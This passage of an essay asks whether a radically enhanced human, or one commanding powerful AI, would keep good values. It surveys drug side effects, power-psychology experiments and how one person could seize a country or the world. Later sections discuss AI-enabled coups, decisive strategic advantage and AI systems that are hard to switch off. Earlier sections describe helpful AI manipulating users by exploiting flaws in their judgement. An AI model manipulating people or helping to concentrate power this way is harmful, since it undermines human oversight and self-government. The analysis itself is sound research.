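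Estimates of how common impulse control disorders are among Parkinson's patients vary widely. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found them in only 9 of 217 patients, or about 4%, after a specialist had interviewed each suspected case. A Brazilian study, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, used a screening questionnaire and found symptoms in 42 of 90 patients, or 47%. In ICARUS, one of the largest studies to follow patients over time, the figure stayed between 26.5% and 29.3% over two years, according to *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease*. The studies differed in their patients and doses, but also in their definitions and methods. If doctors get such different answers about gambling and overeating, they would have even more trouble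 measuring a subtle loss of compassion in someone much cleverer than they are.

Stopping the drug seems to help, though perhaps not everyone. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, most of these behaviours were more common among people taking agonists than among those who had stopped. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, found only four earlier reports on how often the behaviours go away. Some patients also develop a withdrawal syndrome when they stop, which *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists* lists among the important long-term harms of these drugs.

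Deep brain stimulation raises similar concerns. Surgeons implant electrodes that send regular pulses into the brain, usually to control tremor or stiffness, and some patients or their families have described a change of personality afterwards. These reports are hard to interpret because the disease itself can alter personality, doctors often reduce the patient's drugs after the operation, and someone who can suddenly move freely may behave differently for that reason alone.

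None of this evidence comes from healthy people whom doctors were trying to make more intelligent. It also concerns impulses more than values, because a man who gambles away his savings may still believe he ought to provide for his family. But the drugs, which were designed to help people move, also changed what a substantial minority of patients wanted to do. An intervention large enough to create a superintelligence would affect much more of the brain than these drugs do.

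### Values in unfamiliar situations

Even if the procedure leaves the engineer's values exactly as they were, she may still face distributional shift, a well-known problem in AI in which a mind meets situations unlike those in which it formed its judgement. A program that has learned to recognise cows from photographs of pastures may fail to recognise one on a beach. Programs also have trouble with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately chosen to cause mistakes. Altering an image of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice can make a program identify it as an ostrich.

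In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued that human values probably have the same weaknesses as machine learning systems. He had previously thought that people had something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. The comparison made him more pessimistic. He came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations, and that nobody can say exactly what that range is.

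Dai worried about AI systems that sincerely try to help. They might give people power so quickly that moral development could not keep up, and people's values would then give more or less random answers. They might also invent pleasures that part of the human mind can't resist, as video games and social media already offer in a milder form. If asked for moral advice, they might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. A helpful AI could do this by accident. When it searches millions of possibilities for the one its user will like most, it may find one that exploits a flaw in her judgement, just as a search through altered images finds one that fools an image-recognition program.

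He gave an example of how quickly moral intuitions stop being useful. Suppose that a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. Is it wrong to switch the game off? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never intends to resume it? What if the same creatures are living the same lives in another copy? Leaving the game running could also be wrong, because it could use up resources that would do far more good elsewhere. Most people can ignore such puzzles because they will never have to act on them, but an emulation that can copy itself to do an afternoon's work would face similar ones every day.

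Other people might also try to corrupt her values. Dai thinks manipulation is easier to automate than protection against it. An AI trying to change her mind can check whether it has succeeded, but one protecting her must distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. She could refuse all contact with outsiders, but she would then lose conversations that might correct her mistakes.

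A commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong if there is no higher standard to compare them with, and suggested that someone faced with two completely alien situations might have no preference between them. Dai replied that some values are clearly more arbitrary than others. A preference that a person has examined and can justify deserves more weight than one caused by a cosmic ray striking her brain, and a guess about situations far outside her experience may be more like the cosmic-ray preference. He also suggested that people's values apply to their mental picture of the world, so a misleading picture can misdirect good values. For example, donors to an ineffective charity may care about the poor but misjudge how much their money helps.

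### Shah and Christiano's replies

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought Dai's analogy was weaker than it looked, because people have quick intuitions but can also reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation. Shah agreed that the intuitions would often be terribly wrong in strange circumstances. But explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved, whereas image-recognition programs can fail on pictures almost identical to those they have seen. The objection is serious, because people whose ancestors lived in small bands of foragers have learned to run hospitals and courts.

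Dai answered that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right conclusions, given enough time and friendly critics, but that it is often wrong before then. Another participant trusted instinct more than reflection, because if a grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die, a gut feeling that this is wrong may be the only thing that prevents the killing. Dai accepted that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both may be wrong in the same direction, or one may overrule the other. He saw Nazism and cults as cases in which people had successfully exploited these weaknesses in others. Shah agreed, on balance, that there are probably arguments that would persuade careful people of false conclusions.

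Shah's historical evidence is also less reassuring for the engineer than for humanity. People adapted to cities and modern medicine over many generations, and many of them argued about each change and could see where it had gone badly. The engineer would change more than that within a year, and nobody around her could check her reasoning.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Dai that people behave badly in some situations, and that good deliberation is much harder than manipulation. He disagreed mainly about how urgent and how solvable the problem is compared with others in AI safety. He thought people could learn which pressures corrupt values, and could build AI systems that are especially good at helping users work out what they want. Institutions could also help, for example by requiring safe default settings on technologies that might manipulate people. This research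 programme is reasonable, but it would have to produce results before the first radical enhancement to help the engineer much.

### Growth and corruption

Value drift can be hard to distinguish from moral improvement, because people often endorse a moral change only after it has happened. If someone asked the engineer before the enhancement which changes she would accept, and later counted any other change as drift, this test could flag an improvement. A man who grew up believing that women should not vote might have been horrified to learn that he would one day disagree, but he would have been wrong to prevent the change. Benson-Tilsen argues that values depend on understanding, so a more capable person might improve her values by understanding more.

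Her later approval is no better as a test, because people can be somewhat embarrassed by their old values whether they have become wiser or been corrupted. If the enhancement made her callous, for example, she would probably regard her former compassion as sentimental.

*Value systematization* describes a process in AI systems that shows why the two are so hard to separate. A mind may come to treat its old values as examples of simpler, broader ones. The engineer might begin by caring about her children, her patients and her town, and later decide that she had really wanted to reduce suffering all along. This could make her more generous to strangers. It could also convince her that her children have no special claim on her, or that she may sacrifice the town if that would reduce suffering overall. Moral philosophers often make arguments of this kind, and they disagree about which of these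 conclusions would be an improvement.

One could instead judge the change by how it came about, but this test is unreliable. A change of mind seems more like growth if she can explain her reasons for it than if a surgeon altered a circuit. But a persuasive false argument would also give her reasons, and a physical change to her brain may be what lets her see a good reason for the first time.

Emulation would at least allow an experiment in which researchers present an unedited copy of the person with the arguments that changed the enhanced version's mind. If the copy also found them convincing, the editing probably didn't cause the change of mind, although the arguments might still be wrong. If the copy rejected them, the researchers would have to decide whether it had spotted a mistake or failed to understand.

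A person could avoid this problem by fixing her values before the enhancement. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could preserve a detailed record of values for millions or even billions of years, with copies in many places to protect against accidents. But the record would also preserve any moral mistakes, and strictly enforcing it would prevent her values from improving.

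### Small, reversible steps

The most obvious safeguard is to enhance people gradually and undo any step that goes wrong. This might be possible with a biological brain, because doctors could add a few connections or transplant a few neurons at a time and watch the results. Salamon notes that an emulation could save a copy of itself at a good moment and restart from it later.

In *decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano argues more broadly that humanity should take its time even if it becomes possible to make people much smarter at once. His reason is that the kinds of moral change people know and trust have come from many people talking, making small adjustments and raising new generations.

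Small steps are not enough to preserve the engineer's values if each check compares her only with her previous version. In the model above, each round changed kindness by an amount that might look harmless, but forty rounds changed it a great deal. Her supervisors would have to compare each new version with the original and then decide how much of the difference was growth.

She might also refuse to go back. Restoring an earlier copy means losing everything she has learned since, and if her values have changed, she no longer wants the reversal she must agree to. Somebody else would therefore need the power to restore the old copy, and could use it to keep her obedient. Salamon jokes that Big Brother could use saved copies to hold people's goals in place. Some effects could not be undone in any case. A genetically edited child cannot return to her original genome, and restoring an emulation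 does not reverse what it has already done to other people.

### Unenhanced people as judges

Friends and colleagues who have not had the procedure would keep their ordinary values, and might notice changes that the engineer could not see in herself. They could ask whether she still keeps promises, visits her parents and admits mistakes. Relatives of patients with a gambling problem can similarly notice changes that the patients miss.

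This works best for changes in everyday conduct. If she proposed to reorganise the world's food supply, the judges would need to know whether the plan was wise, and they might not be able to follow her reasons. They could reject every plan they did not understand, but that would give up most of the benefit of making her superintelligent. If they relied on her explanation, she could mislead them much more easily than they could detect it.

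A chain of judges might do better. The first person would receive only a small enhancement, and ordinary people would watch her for several years before she helped judge someone slightly more able. Each judge could then understand most of what the next person was doing. But small errors would accumulate along the chain too, especially if the procedure had the same side effect on every member. The chain would also be slow, so a rival who skipped it would soon be ahead.

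### Idealised humans in a protected setting

Dai proposed a different kind of judge, a group of human emulations in a safe and familiar virtual environment, with company, all the time they need, and no outsiders who can manipulate them. He suggested that an AI's ultimate goal should be whatever this group would conclude after long reflection. Running the group might take too much computing power at first, so the AI would learn from ordinary people in the meantime. If those people later became corrupted, it could stop relying on them and work out what the protected group would have decided. The same arrangement could supervise an enhanced human.

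Shah objected that people in a difficult situation may understand it better than people imagining it from somewhere comfortable. Christiano replied that the protected group could choose to have any experience it considered useful, and could wait until it was ready. Shah accepted this. Members of the group might still realise that they were in a simulation and behave differently, or might favour their own interests over those of people outside. Someone would also have to choose the members, and the plan requires accurate emulations, the minds whose values would be hardest to reproduce. The plan also raises the moral question of whether anyone may treat an emulation this way.

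Christiano has suggested a looser version in which people let AI systems compete for them. The systems would earn money and fight off threats while the humans thought about what they really wanted at their own pace. But he worries that competition also keeps people sane. A community with terrible standards of evidence normally loses ground to communities with better ones, but in a protected setting it could repeat its mistakes indefinitely. In a comment on the proposal, Dai asked what would motivate people to think carefully if they no longer had to compete for status and allies. Humanity may have reasoned as well as it has only because rivals punished the worst errors. A superintelligent engineer with no rivals would have this problem even without a protected setting.

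### Solving alignment first

Perhaps nobody should attempt radical enhancement before researchers know how to make an AI much more capable without changing its goals. The argument for waiting is that turning a human into a superintelligence poses a closely related problem, since the person's values must also survive a huge increase in ability. Supporters of enhancement reply that a human starts with good values and needs only modest changes. That is plausible for a child with an IQ of 170, but much less so for an emulation after forty rounds of selection.

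However, a solution for AI might not transfer to humans. According to *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, most current work does not try to produce values that would stay stable if the AI began to reflect on them. A method that makes an AI follow its instructions reliably could still be very useful, but it would not tell the engineer how to reconsider her deepest values without losing them.

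Many advocates want cleverer humans because they doubt that present researchers can solve alignment, so a rule that alignment must come first would deprive them of the people they are counting on. They could avoid this by limiting the first enhancements to a few standard deviations, close to the range in which exceptional people already live with recognisably human values. The enhanced people could then work on alignment theory before anyone went further. This plan depends on everyone else being willing to wait, and it would not slow down a person with an ordinary brain whose AI gives her more power every month.

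## Does power make people behave worse?

Someone who commands an increasingly powerful AI keeps her original brain, so no enhancement procedure can have damaged her values. But she gains power over other people, and if power corrupts, that alone could make her dangerous. The saying that power corrupts mixes three claims. Power may change people, so that someone who is decent when she takes control is worse a few years later. It may reveal what people were already like, because they no longer have to please anyone. Or ruthless people may try harder than others to get power.

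Each claim has a different implication for choosing the first superintelligent person. If power changes people, even a careful choice offers limited protection. If it reveals character, a good test of character might be enough. If ruthless people seek power, drawing a name at random could be safer than inviting applications.

Psychologists have tested whether power makes people behave worse by giving it to randomly chosen people and comparing them with others who did not get it. Observing real leaders cannot answer this question, because a corrupt minister may have been corrupt before she took office.

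### Supervisors and workers

In 1972 David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers in a simulated company. Half of them could raise or cut a worker's pay or transfer him, while the other half could only use words. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the students with formal powers relied on persuasion in only 16% of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. The figure for the other group was 100%, but the comparison means little because those students had no other option.

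Students with formal powers gave their workers lower ratings than the other students did, and were more likely to think that the workers were trying hard only because of outside pressures such as pay. Only 35% of the students with formal powers wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 79% of the others. However, each group had only 14 people, so these percentages represent five students and eleven students.

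MacLellan tried to repeat the experiment but recruited only seven students. They used threats in two of 28 attempts, and he suggested that norms of management had become gentler. But every student with formal powers had offered a pay rise, which is also a use of power, so the contrast with 1972 is smaller than it looks. *Why's My Boss Always Holding Me Down?* (Georgesen and Harris, 1998) combined the available studies of performance ratings and gives Kipnis better support. As people's power increased, they rated others more harshly and themselves more kindly, although the size of the effect depended a good deal on the method.

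### Boldness and perspective-taking

The most influential theory in the field comes from Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson. They proposed in 2003 that power makes people notice rewards, feel good and act freely, while a lack of power makes them notice threats and hold back. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combined 1,712 results from 269,534 participants and found the theory well supported. Power seemed to affect behaviour mainly through people's emotions.

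This theory predicts that power makes people bolder, but not necessarily worse. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Tyler Sabey, who led the analysis, compares power to caffeine because it strengthens the tendencies people already have. The analysis found that powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also to take risks, behave aggressively and sexually harass people.

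In many experiments on power, researchers ask participants to write about a time when they had power, rather than giving them any. The researchers assume that the memory puts participants in the same state of mind. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues used this method and then asked people to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Someone who draws the E so that it reads correctly to herself but backwards to everyone else has presumably not considered how others see it. About 33% of those who remembered having power did this, compared with 12% of those who remembered being under someone else's power.

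The result has not replicated well. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with many student samples, and FORRT's replication database lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) found an overall odds ratio of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33). An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so these data are consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

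The memory exercise may be the problem. In two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the usual exercises did not make participants feel more powerful. Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues found that the effect depends on how easily people can recall having power, which could explain why it appears in some groups and not in others. In any case, these experiments are a poor guide to how someone who really can do what she likes would behave.

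### Leaders who divide money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly picked 162 leaders from 478 students at a Swiss business school. Each leader decided alone how to divide real money with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. An antisocial choice gave the leader more money but cost the followers more than the leader gained.

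A leader with one follower and three options had a 39% chance of choosing antisocially. Adding two followers, or adding a fourth, more selfish option, raised this to about 60%, and doing both raised it to 78%.

A second experiment followed 168 leaders over fifteen rounds. Beforehand, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% named the antisocial option. Everyone learned the result. All the leaders began with one follower, but 72 of them received two more after the fifth round and an extra option after the tenth. The payoffs, in points worth two cents each, were:

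| Choice | Leader | Single follower | Each of three followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Antisocial | 150 | 10 | 50 |
| Very antisocial | 250 | not available | 10 |

Among leaders who had not called the antisocial option responsible, 47% of those with low power never used it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with high power. High-power leaders also behaved worse with each stage. Their chance of choosing the antisocial option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%, while the chance for low-power leaders stayed at about 14%.

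Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A leader who takes an amount *x* gets

U = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

In the formula, *L* is the money she starts with, *l* is her gain from each unit she takes, and *n* is the most that others consider fair. Each unit beyond *n* causes her *c(p)* in guilt, which falls as her power *p* rises. She always takes at least *n*, and takes more only if *l* is greater than *c(p)*. Once power has lowered her guilt below *l*, she takes all she can. A student in a laboratory can take a few dollars, but a superintelligent person might be able to take almost everything.

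However, the payoffs in the table could also explain this result. With three followers, the leader still gains 50 points, but each follower loses 20 instead of 60. The last option triples the gain. Leaders might therefore take more even if their consciences had not changed, because the harm to each person looked smaller or the prize was bigger. The experiment shows that people behave worse when power and temptation grow together, as they usually do outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that power altered anyone's character.

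The participants were business students about 21 years old, like those of Kipnis. MacLellan describes experiments in which business and economics students were less willing than nurses to contribute to a common fund. Even among leaders with little power, more than half broke their own rule at least once.

### Does power reveal character?

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found evidence that power affects people differently depending on their moral identity, which is how important being fair, honest and kind is to someone's view of herself. In one study, 102 undergraduates could each take up to ten points from a shared pot. Taking more improved a student's chance of winning $100, but there would be no prize if the group emptied the pot. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After writing about a time when they had power,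 those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. The study relied on the memory exercise that later researchers found unreliable, though a survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern.

MacLellan describes a similar result from a 2001 study in which Serena Chen and colleagues let students divide work between themselves and absent people. Students who saw relationships as exchanges assigned more of the work to the others, while those who felt responsible for others' welfare took on more themselves.

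Bendahan and colleagues had less encouraging results. Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but gaining power affected them about as much as it did everyone else. Testosterone made more difference, with power having more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high levels as on those with low levels. Mead (2018) suggested that narcissism might explain this difference, if power strengthens a sense of entitlement most in people with high testosterone.

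If honest people behave better at first but deteriorate at the same rate, a character test would only delay bad behavior. The two sets of experiments measured different traits in different ways, so they do not directly contradict each other. But the money experiment deserves more weight in deciding whether to rely on such a test for a superintelligent person, because its leaders had real power.

Being watched may matter as much as character. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that temporary feelings of power had no overall effect on how much people helped others. People who felt powerful helped considerably more when others could see what they did, and seemed to help less when nobody could, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Only ten results concern visible behaviour,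 and the appendix appears to list two of the experiments twice, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the pattern makes sense if powerful people still care about their reputation. A superintelligent person could hide most of what she did, and might not need anyone's good opinion.

She might also stop noticing that she was breaking her own rules. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a collection of research summaries, describes a 2012 experiment in which Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval asked people what would be a fair division in several games, had them play for money a week later, and then asked again. People had adjusted their principles to suit the role they had played and the choices they had made. This would be value drift caused by the position alone, without any change to the brain.

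### Who seeks power?

Philip Zimbardo's 1971 Stanford prison experiment is often cited as proof that power corrupts, but its results may partly reflect who volunteered. Zimbardo randomly made some students guards and others prisoners, and stopped after six days because of the guards' abuses. All the students had answered an advertisement for a study of prison life. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* describes later research in which such volunteers scored higher on aggressiveness, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people) and lower on empathy and altruism. Not all the guards were cruel, either. Some were kind to the prisoners or offered to run errands to get away from the cruelty.

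Psychologists call narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy the dark triad. Studies of leadership find that narcissistic people are somewhat more likely than others to become leaders but are no better at leading on average. Psychopathic people are only slightly more likely to become leaders, and tend to do worse in the role. These tendencies are weak, but tough competition could magnify them. Suppose 1% of people would be dangerous with great power, as implied by Benson-Tilsen's guess that 99% are beneficent or neutral. If dangerous people were ten times as likely as others to compete for the position, they would make up about 9% of the competitors. If they were also ten times as likely to win, about half of the winners would be dangerous.

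How powerful people behave also depends on whom others choose to give power to. Across 14 studies with 1,704 participants, *How norm violations shape social hierarchies* found that people who ranked low in society were more willing than high-ranking people to give power to someone who breaks norms. Elections and popular support may therefore not keep norm breakers out of power.

Choosing someone with no ambition would avoid some of these problems but could create another. In research described by the British Psychological Society, Melissa Williams and colleagues asked 372 people to recall a time when they had felt in control, and about 10% could not. They then argued that sexual aggression is most likely when people who have long felt powerless suddenly gain power. The safest candidate may be someone who has already held some power, treated people well and stepped down when her term ended.

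### Intelligence and antisocial behaviour

If cleverer people behaved much better, uplift might offset some of these dangers. Criminologists have consistently found that people who commit crimes score about eight points lower on intelligence tests, on average, than people who don't. The gap may exist partly because the police catch less intelligent offenders more easily, and partly because poverty and failure at school contribute to both low scores and crime. In a survey by the criminologist J. C. Oleson, people with very high IQs admitted to more offences than a comparison group, though the volunteers may not have been typical.

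Higher intelligence may also reduce crime because intelligent people can usually earn more from a legal career than from robbery, and are better at foreseeing punishment. Neither reason would apply to a superintelligent person who could take what she wanted and whom nobody could punish.

The link between intelligence and the traits behind serious cruelty is weaker. A 2013 review by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues found no consistent relationship between intelligence and any part of the dark triad. Bendahan and colleagues also tested their leaders' intelligence, but do not list it among the characteristics that predicted a rise in antisocial choices, which surprisingly included conscientiousness.

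Many intelligent people have committed atrocities. When the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested the IQs of the leading Nazis at Nuremberg, most scored well above average, and Hermann Göring scored 138. None of this evidence concerns people whose intelligence is far above the human range. Greater intelligence might lead someone to better moral views, as John Harris hopes, but the available data give little reason to count on it.

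### Rulers with few constraints

Rulers have held far more power than any student in an experiment, and for much longer. Political scientists have repeatedly found that governments imprison, torture and kill fewer of their own citizens where elections, courts and legislatures limit the leader. Erica Frantz and colleagues (2020) compared dictatorships and found that repression increased as power moved from a party or army to one person. It is hard to tell how much of this is the effect of power, since a leader who already plans to repress people has good reason to remove the limits first.

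Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) partly avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths is more or less random. Economic growth often changed noticeably after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but not after the death of a democratic leader. This suggests that a country's economy depends much more on who is in charge when constraints on the leader are weak. Some autocrats did a lot of good for their economies, so the finding doesn't mean that unconstrained power is always harmful.

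Leopold II ruled Belgium as a constitutional monarch who needed the support of parliament, and during his reign the country restricted child labour and gave all men the vote. From 1885 he also owned the Congo as his private property. His agents there forced villages to collect rubber by taking hostages and mutilating and killing people, and historians think that millions died from violence, hunger and disease. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses the case to argue that leaders treat people well when they need those people's support. Racism and distance must also have made the cruelty easier, but Leopold's personality can't explain the difference, since he ruled both places.

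Every ruler so far has needed other people to carry out orders. Even in the Congo, Leopold needed soldiers and clerks, and an international campaign eventually forced him to give the colony up. If the engineer had machines to carry out her orders, nobody could restrain her by refusing, and neither the experiments nor history can show directly how she would behave.

### Would secure abundance remove the motives for cruelty?

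One hopeful argument is that much cruelty comes from fear and scarcity, and that a superintelligent person would suffer from neither. Dictators have good reason to be afraid. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders had overthrown about two-thirds of them. A ruler who didn't depend on generals wouldn't need to purge them, and she wouldn't need forced labour if machines could produce whatever she wanted.

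In an online debate, one participant said that extra wealth soon stops making people much happier, so someone who received ten million dollars would probably invest it safely rather than take large risks to reach ten trillion. Another replied that plenty of people want wealth and power, and that the main reason nobody has ever gained total control is that it was too hard. The second participant would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people, given the chance, wanted to take the ten trillion without others' consent.

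Diminishing returns to wealth discourage a grab for power only when it is likely to fail, and superintelligence would make failure less likely. Suppose that every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount to a person's happiness. Moving from ten million to ten trillion dollars is six such increases, and losing 99% of ten million is two such decreases. Risking that loss for that gain is worthwhile if the chance of success *p* satisfies 6*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 25%.

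The history of rulers who were already rich and secure only partly supports the hopeful argument. Leopold was wealthy and his throne was safe, but he still wanted a colony, and the profits paid for grand buildings. Saddam Hussein's son Uday had more money than he could use, and reportedly had Iraqi footballers beaten when they lost. The leaders of the Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities and caused the deaths of around a fifth of its people or more. They wanted to create a new kind of society rather than get rich, so abundance would not have changed their aim.

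Jigme Singye Wangchuck, king of Bhutan until 2006, is a better example for optimists. He was popular and faced no serious rival, yet he gave up most of his powers, introduced elections and abdicated in favour of his son. But during his reign the government also drove out around 100,000 Nepali-speaking residents, whom it saw as a threat to the national culture. His secure position seems to have made him willing to share power with people he regarded as his own, but it did not protect these residents.

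Some motives for cruelty depend on other people's attitudes, which wealth can't buy. Researchers who varied power and status separately found that people with power but little respect chose the most humiliating tasks for their partners, such as barking like a dog. A superintelligent ruler could make everyone obey her but might never know whether anyone sincerely admired her.

*Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and links exploitation and aggression to power over others. If this is right, a person could enjoy every comfort and freedom that superintelligence offers without much risk to her character, as long as other people could still refuse to obey her.

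## How could one enhanced person or a small group come to dominate everyone else?

A seizure of power can fail because people refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as head of government. The elected ministers fled, but Kapp could not govern. Many senior civil servants ignored him, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off the city's trains, water and electricity. He gave up within a week. The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

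A takeover becomes easier as the number of people it needs falls, and superintelligent abilities could bring that number close to one. Suppose a plot needs *n* people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^*n*, which is about 0.6% for a hundred people, 60% for ten and 86% for three. This calculation is rough because one person's refusal is not really independent of another's. Plotters choose their partners carefully, and soldiers often wait to see which side is winning.

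### Replacing people one job at a time

Experts are the first people the engineer in the opening example could do without. Someone planning a takeover normally needs lawyers who can find gaps in the constitution and officers who know how the army would respond, and any of them might go to the police. If the engineer can do this thinking herself or have an AI do it, nobody else has to know the plan.

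Software would probably replace officials next. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 residents, and even more informers. They opened letters, listened to phone calls and wrote up what they heard. Software could do most of this work, without the risk that an employee would take pity on a neighbour and warn them.

Workers have power over a government because it depends on what they produce. Governments with large oil revenues can already ignore their citizens more than governments that rely on income tax can. If machines produced nearly everything and the engineer controlled them, a general strike like the one in Berlin would hardly affect her. This could happen without a plot. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list economic concentration among the ways AI could concentrate power,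 and point out that ownership is already much more unequal than income.

Soldiers would be the last people a ruler could replace, because someone would first have to build the drones and robots to do their work. Until then, a human army could still refuse to fire on a crowd, even if the ruler had automated everything else.

Other people may also come to depend more on the engineer, who needs them less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI system, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no other way to run its essential services. If hospitals and power grids depended on systems that only the engineer could maintain, she could threaten to go on strike herself.

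### Decisive strategic advantage

Controlling one country is much easier than controlling the world, because other governments have their own armies. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. Whether a head start in AI or enhancement could produce one depends heavily on how fast abilities are growing.

Suppose that the leader and her closest rival improve at the same rate, but she is *L* months ahead. If ability doubles every *d* months, she is ahead by a ratio of

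2^(*L*/*d*)

If two rivals' abilities both double every three months, the one with a six-month lead is 4 times as able as the other (2^2). If they double every month, the same lead makes her 64 times as able (2^6). A company that is half a year ahead in a slow industry has a better product, but in a very fast one, its rivals might not be able to understand what it is doing.

The ratio stays constant in this model because both sides keep doubling at the same pace. If their growth rates rise over time, the ratio rises too, even if the leader stays the same amount of time ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example where one economy is about 20 times as large as another at time 1 and about 150 times as large at time 2. These figures fit an economy whose size is e^(*t*²), if the leader is one unit of time ahead. The ratio is then e^((*t*+1)² − *t*²), or e^(2*t*+1), which is about 20 when *t*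 is 1 and 148 when *t* is 2.

These ratios are easy to misread because "ability" is vague. They make most sense for something countable, such as the amount of research each side can do in a month. Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first, so 64 times as much research does not produce weapons that are 64 times as good. If each doubling of research improves a missile defence by one equal step, a ratio of 64 puts the leader only six steps ahead.

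Spies can also shorten a lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. In the fastest case above, a rival who stole a month-old copy of the leader's system would cut the ratio from 64 to 2, if the rival had enough computers to run it. Software is easier to steal than a factory, so a lead in AI is less secure than a lead in aircraft production.

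### From a lead to control of the world

A person can be far more capable than everyone else without controlling them. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. The engineer might gain enormous power-to by curing diseases and designing better batteries, and other people might gain some too. Bales concludes that AI systems that seize power would have to become extremely powerful to bring about the most radical forms of human disempowerment, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative. The same caution applies to a human with similar abilities.

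The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, but it did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, most of its soldiers wanted to go home, and occupying the Soviet Union would have required a terrible war even though the Soviets had no nuclear weapons. Soviet spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, also helped end the monopoly sooner.

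*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets out conditions under which superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would have to produce an extremely rapid leap in military capability. If it instead spread gradually through many economies, as new technology did in the Industrial Revolution, the leading developer would not necessarily gain such an advantage. Superintelligence would also have to undermine other countries' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

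*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks the advantage from superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Superintelligence might locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or design an impenetrable missile defence. However, Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks other countries could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

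Fearon's side has an advantage here, because an attacker needs near-perfect results. If a first strike and a missile defence together stopped 99% of a rival's 1,000 warheads, ten would still explode, possibly in ten cities. The attacker also could not test the whole plan beforehand. These risks would deter most people who had something to lose, although someone with shelters, or with copies of herself on several continents, might accept the damage.

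The lead would also have to last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the belief that beyond a certain point the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely or even increase it. The leader would probably have to stop others from catching up, by sabotage or by controlling the supply of computer chips. A rival that expected this might attack while it still could. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of China using force if the United States clearly began to pull away.

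World conquest from outside therefore looks very difficult, even with a large lead. But someone who first took over a major nuclear power would start with its army, industry and nuclear deterrent, and would not have to defeat its armed forces if they already obeyed her.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. The people best placed to do this already run a government, an army or an AI company, so they have legitimate access to the systems they would misuse.

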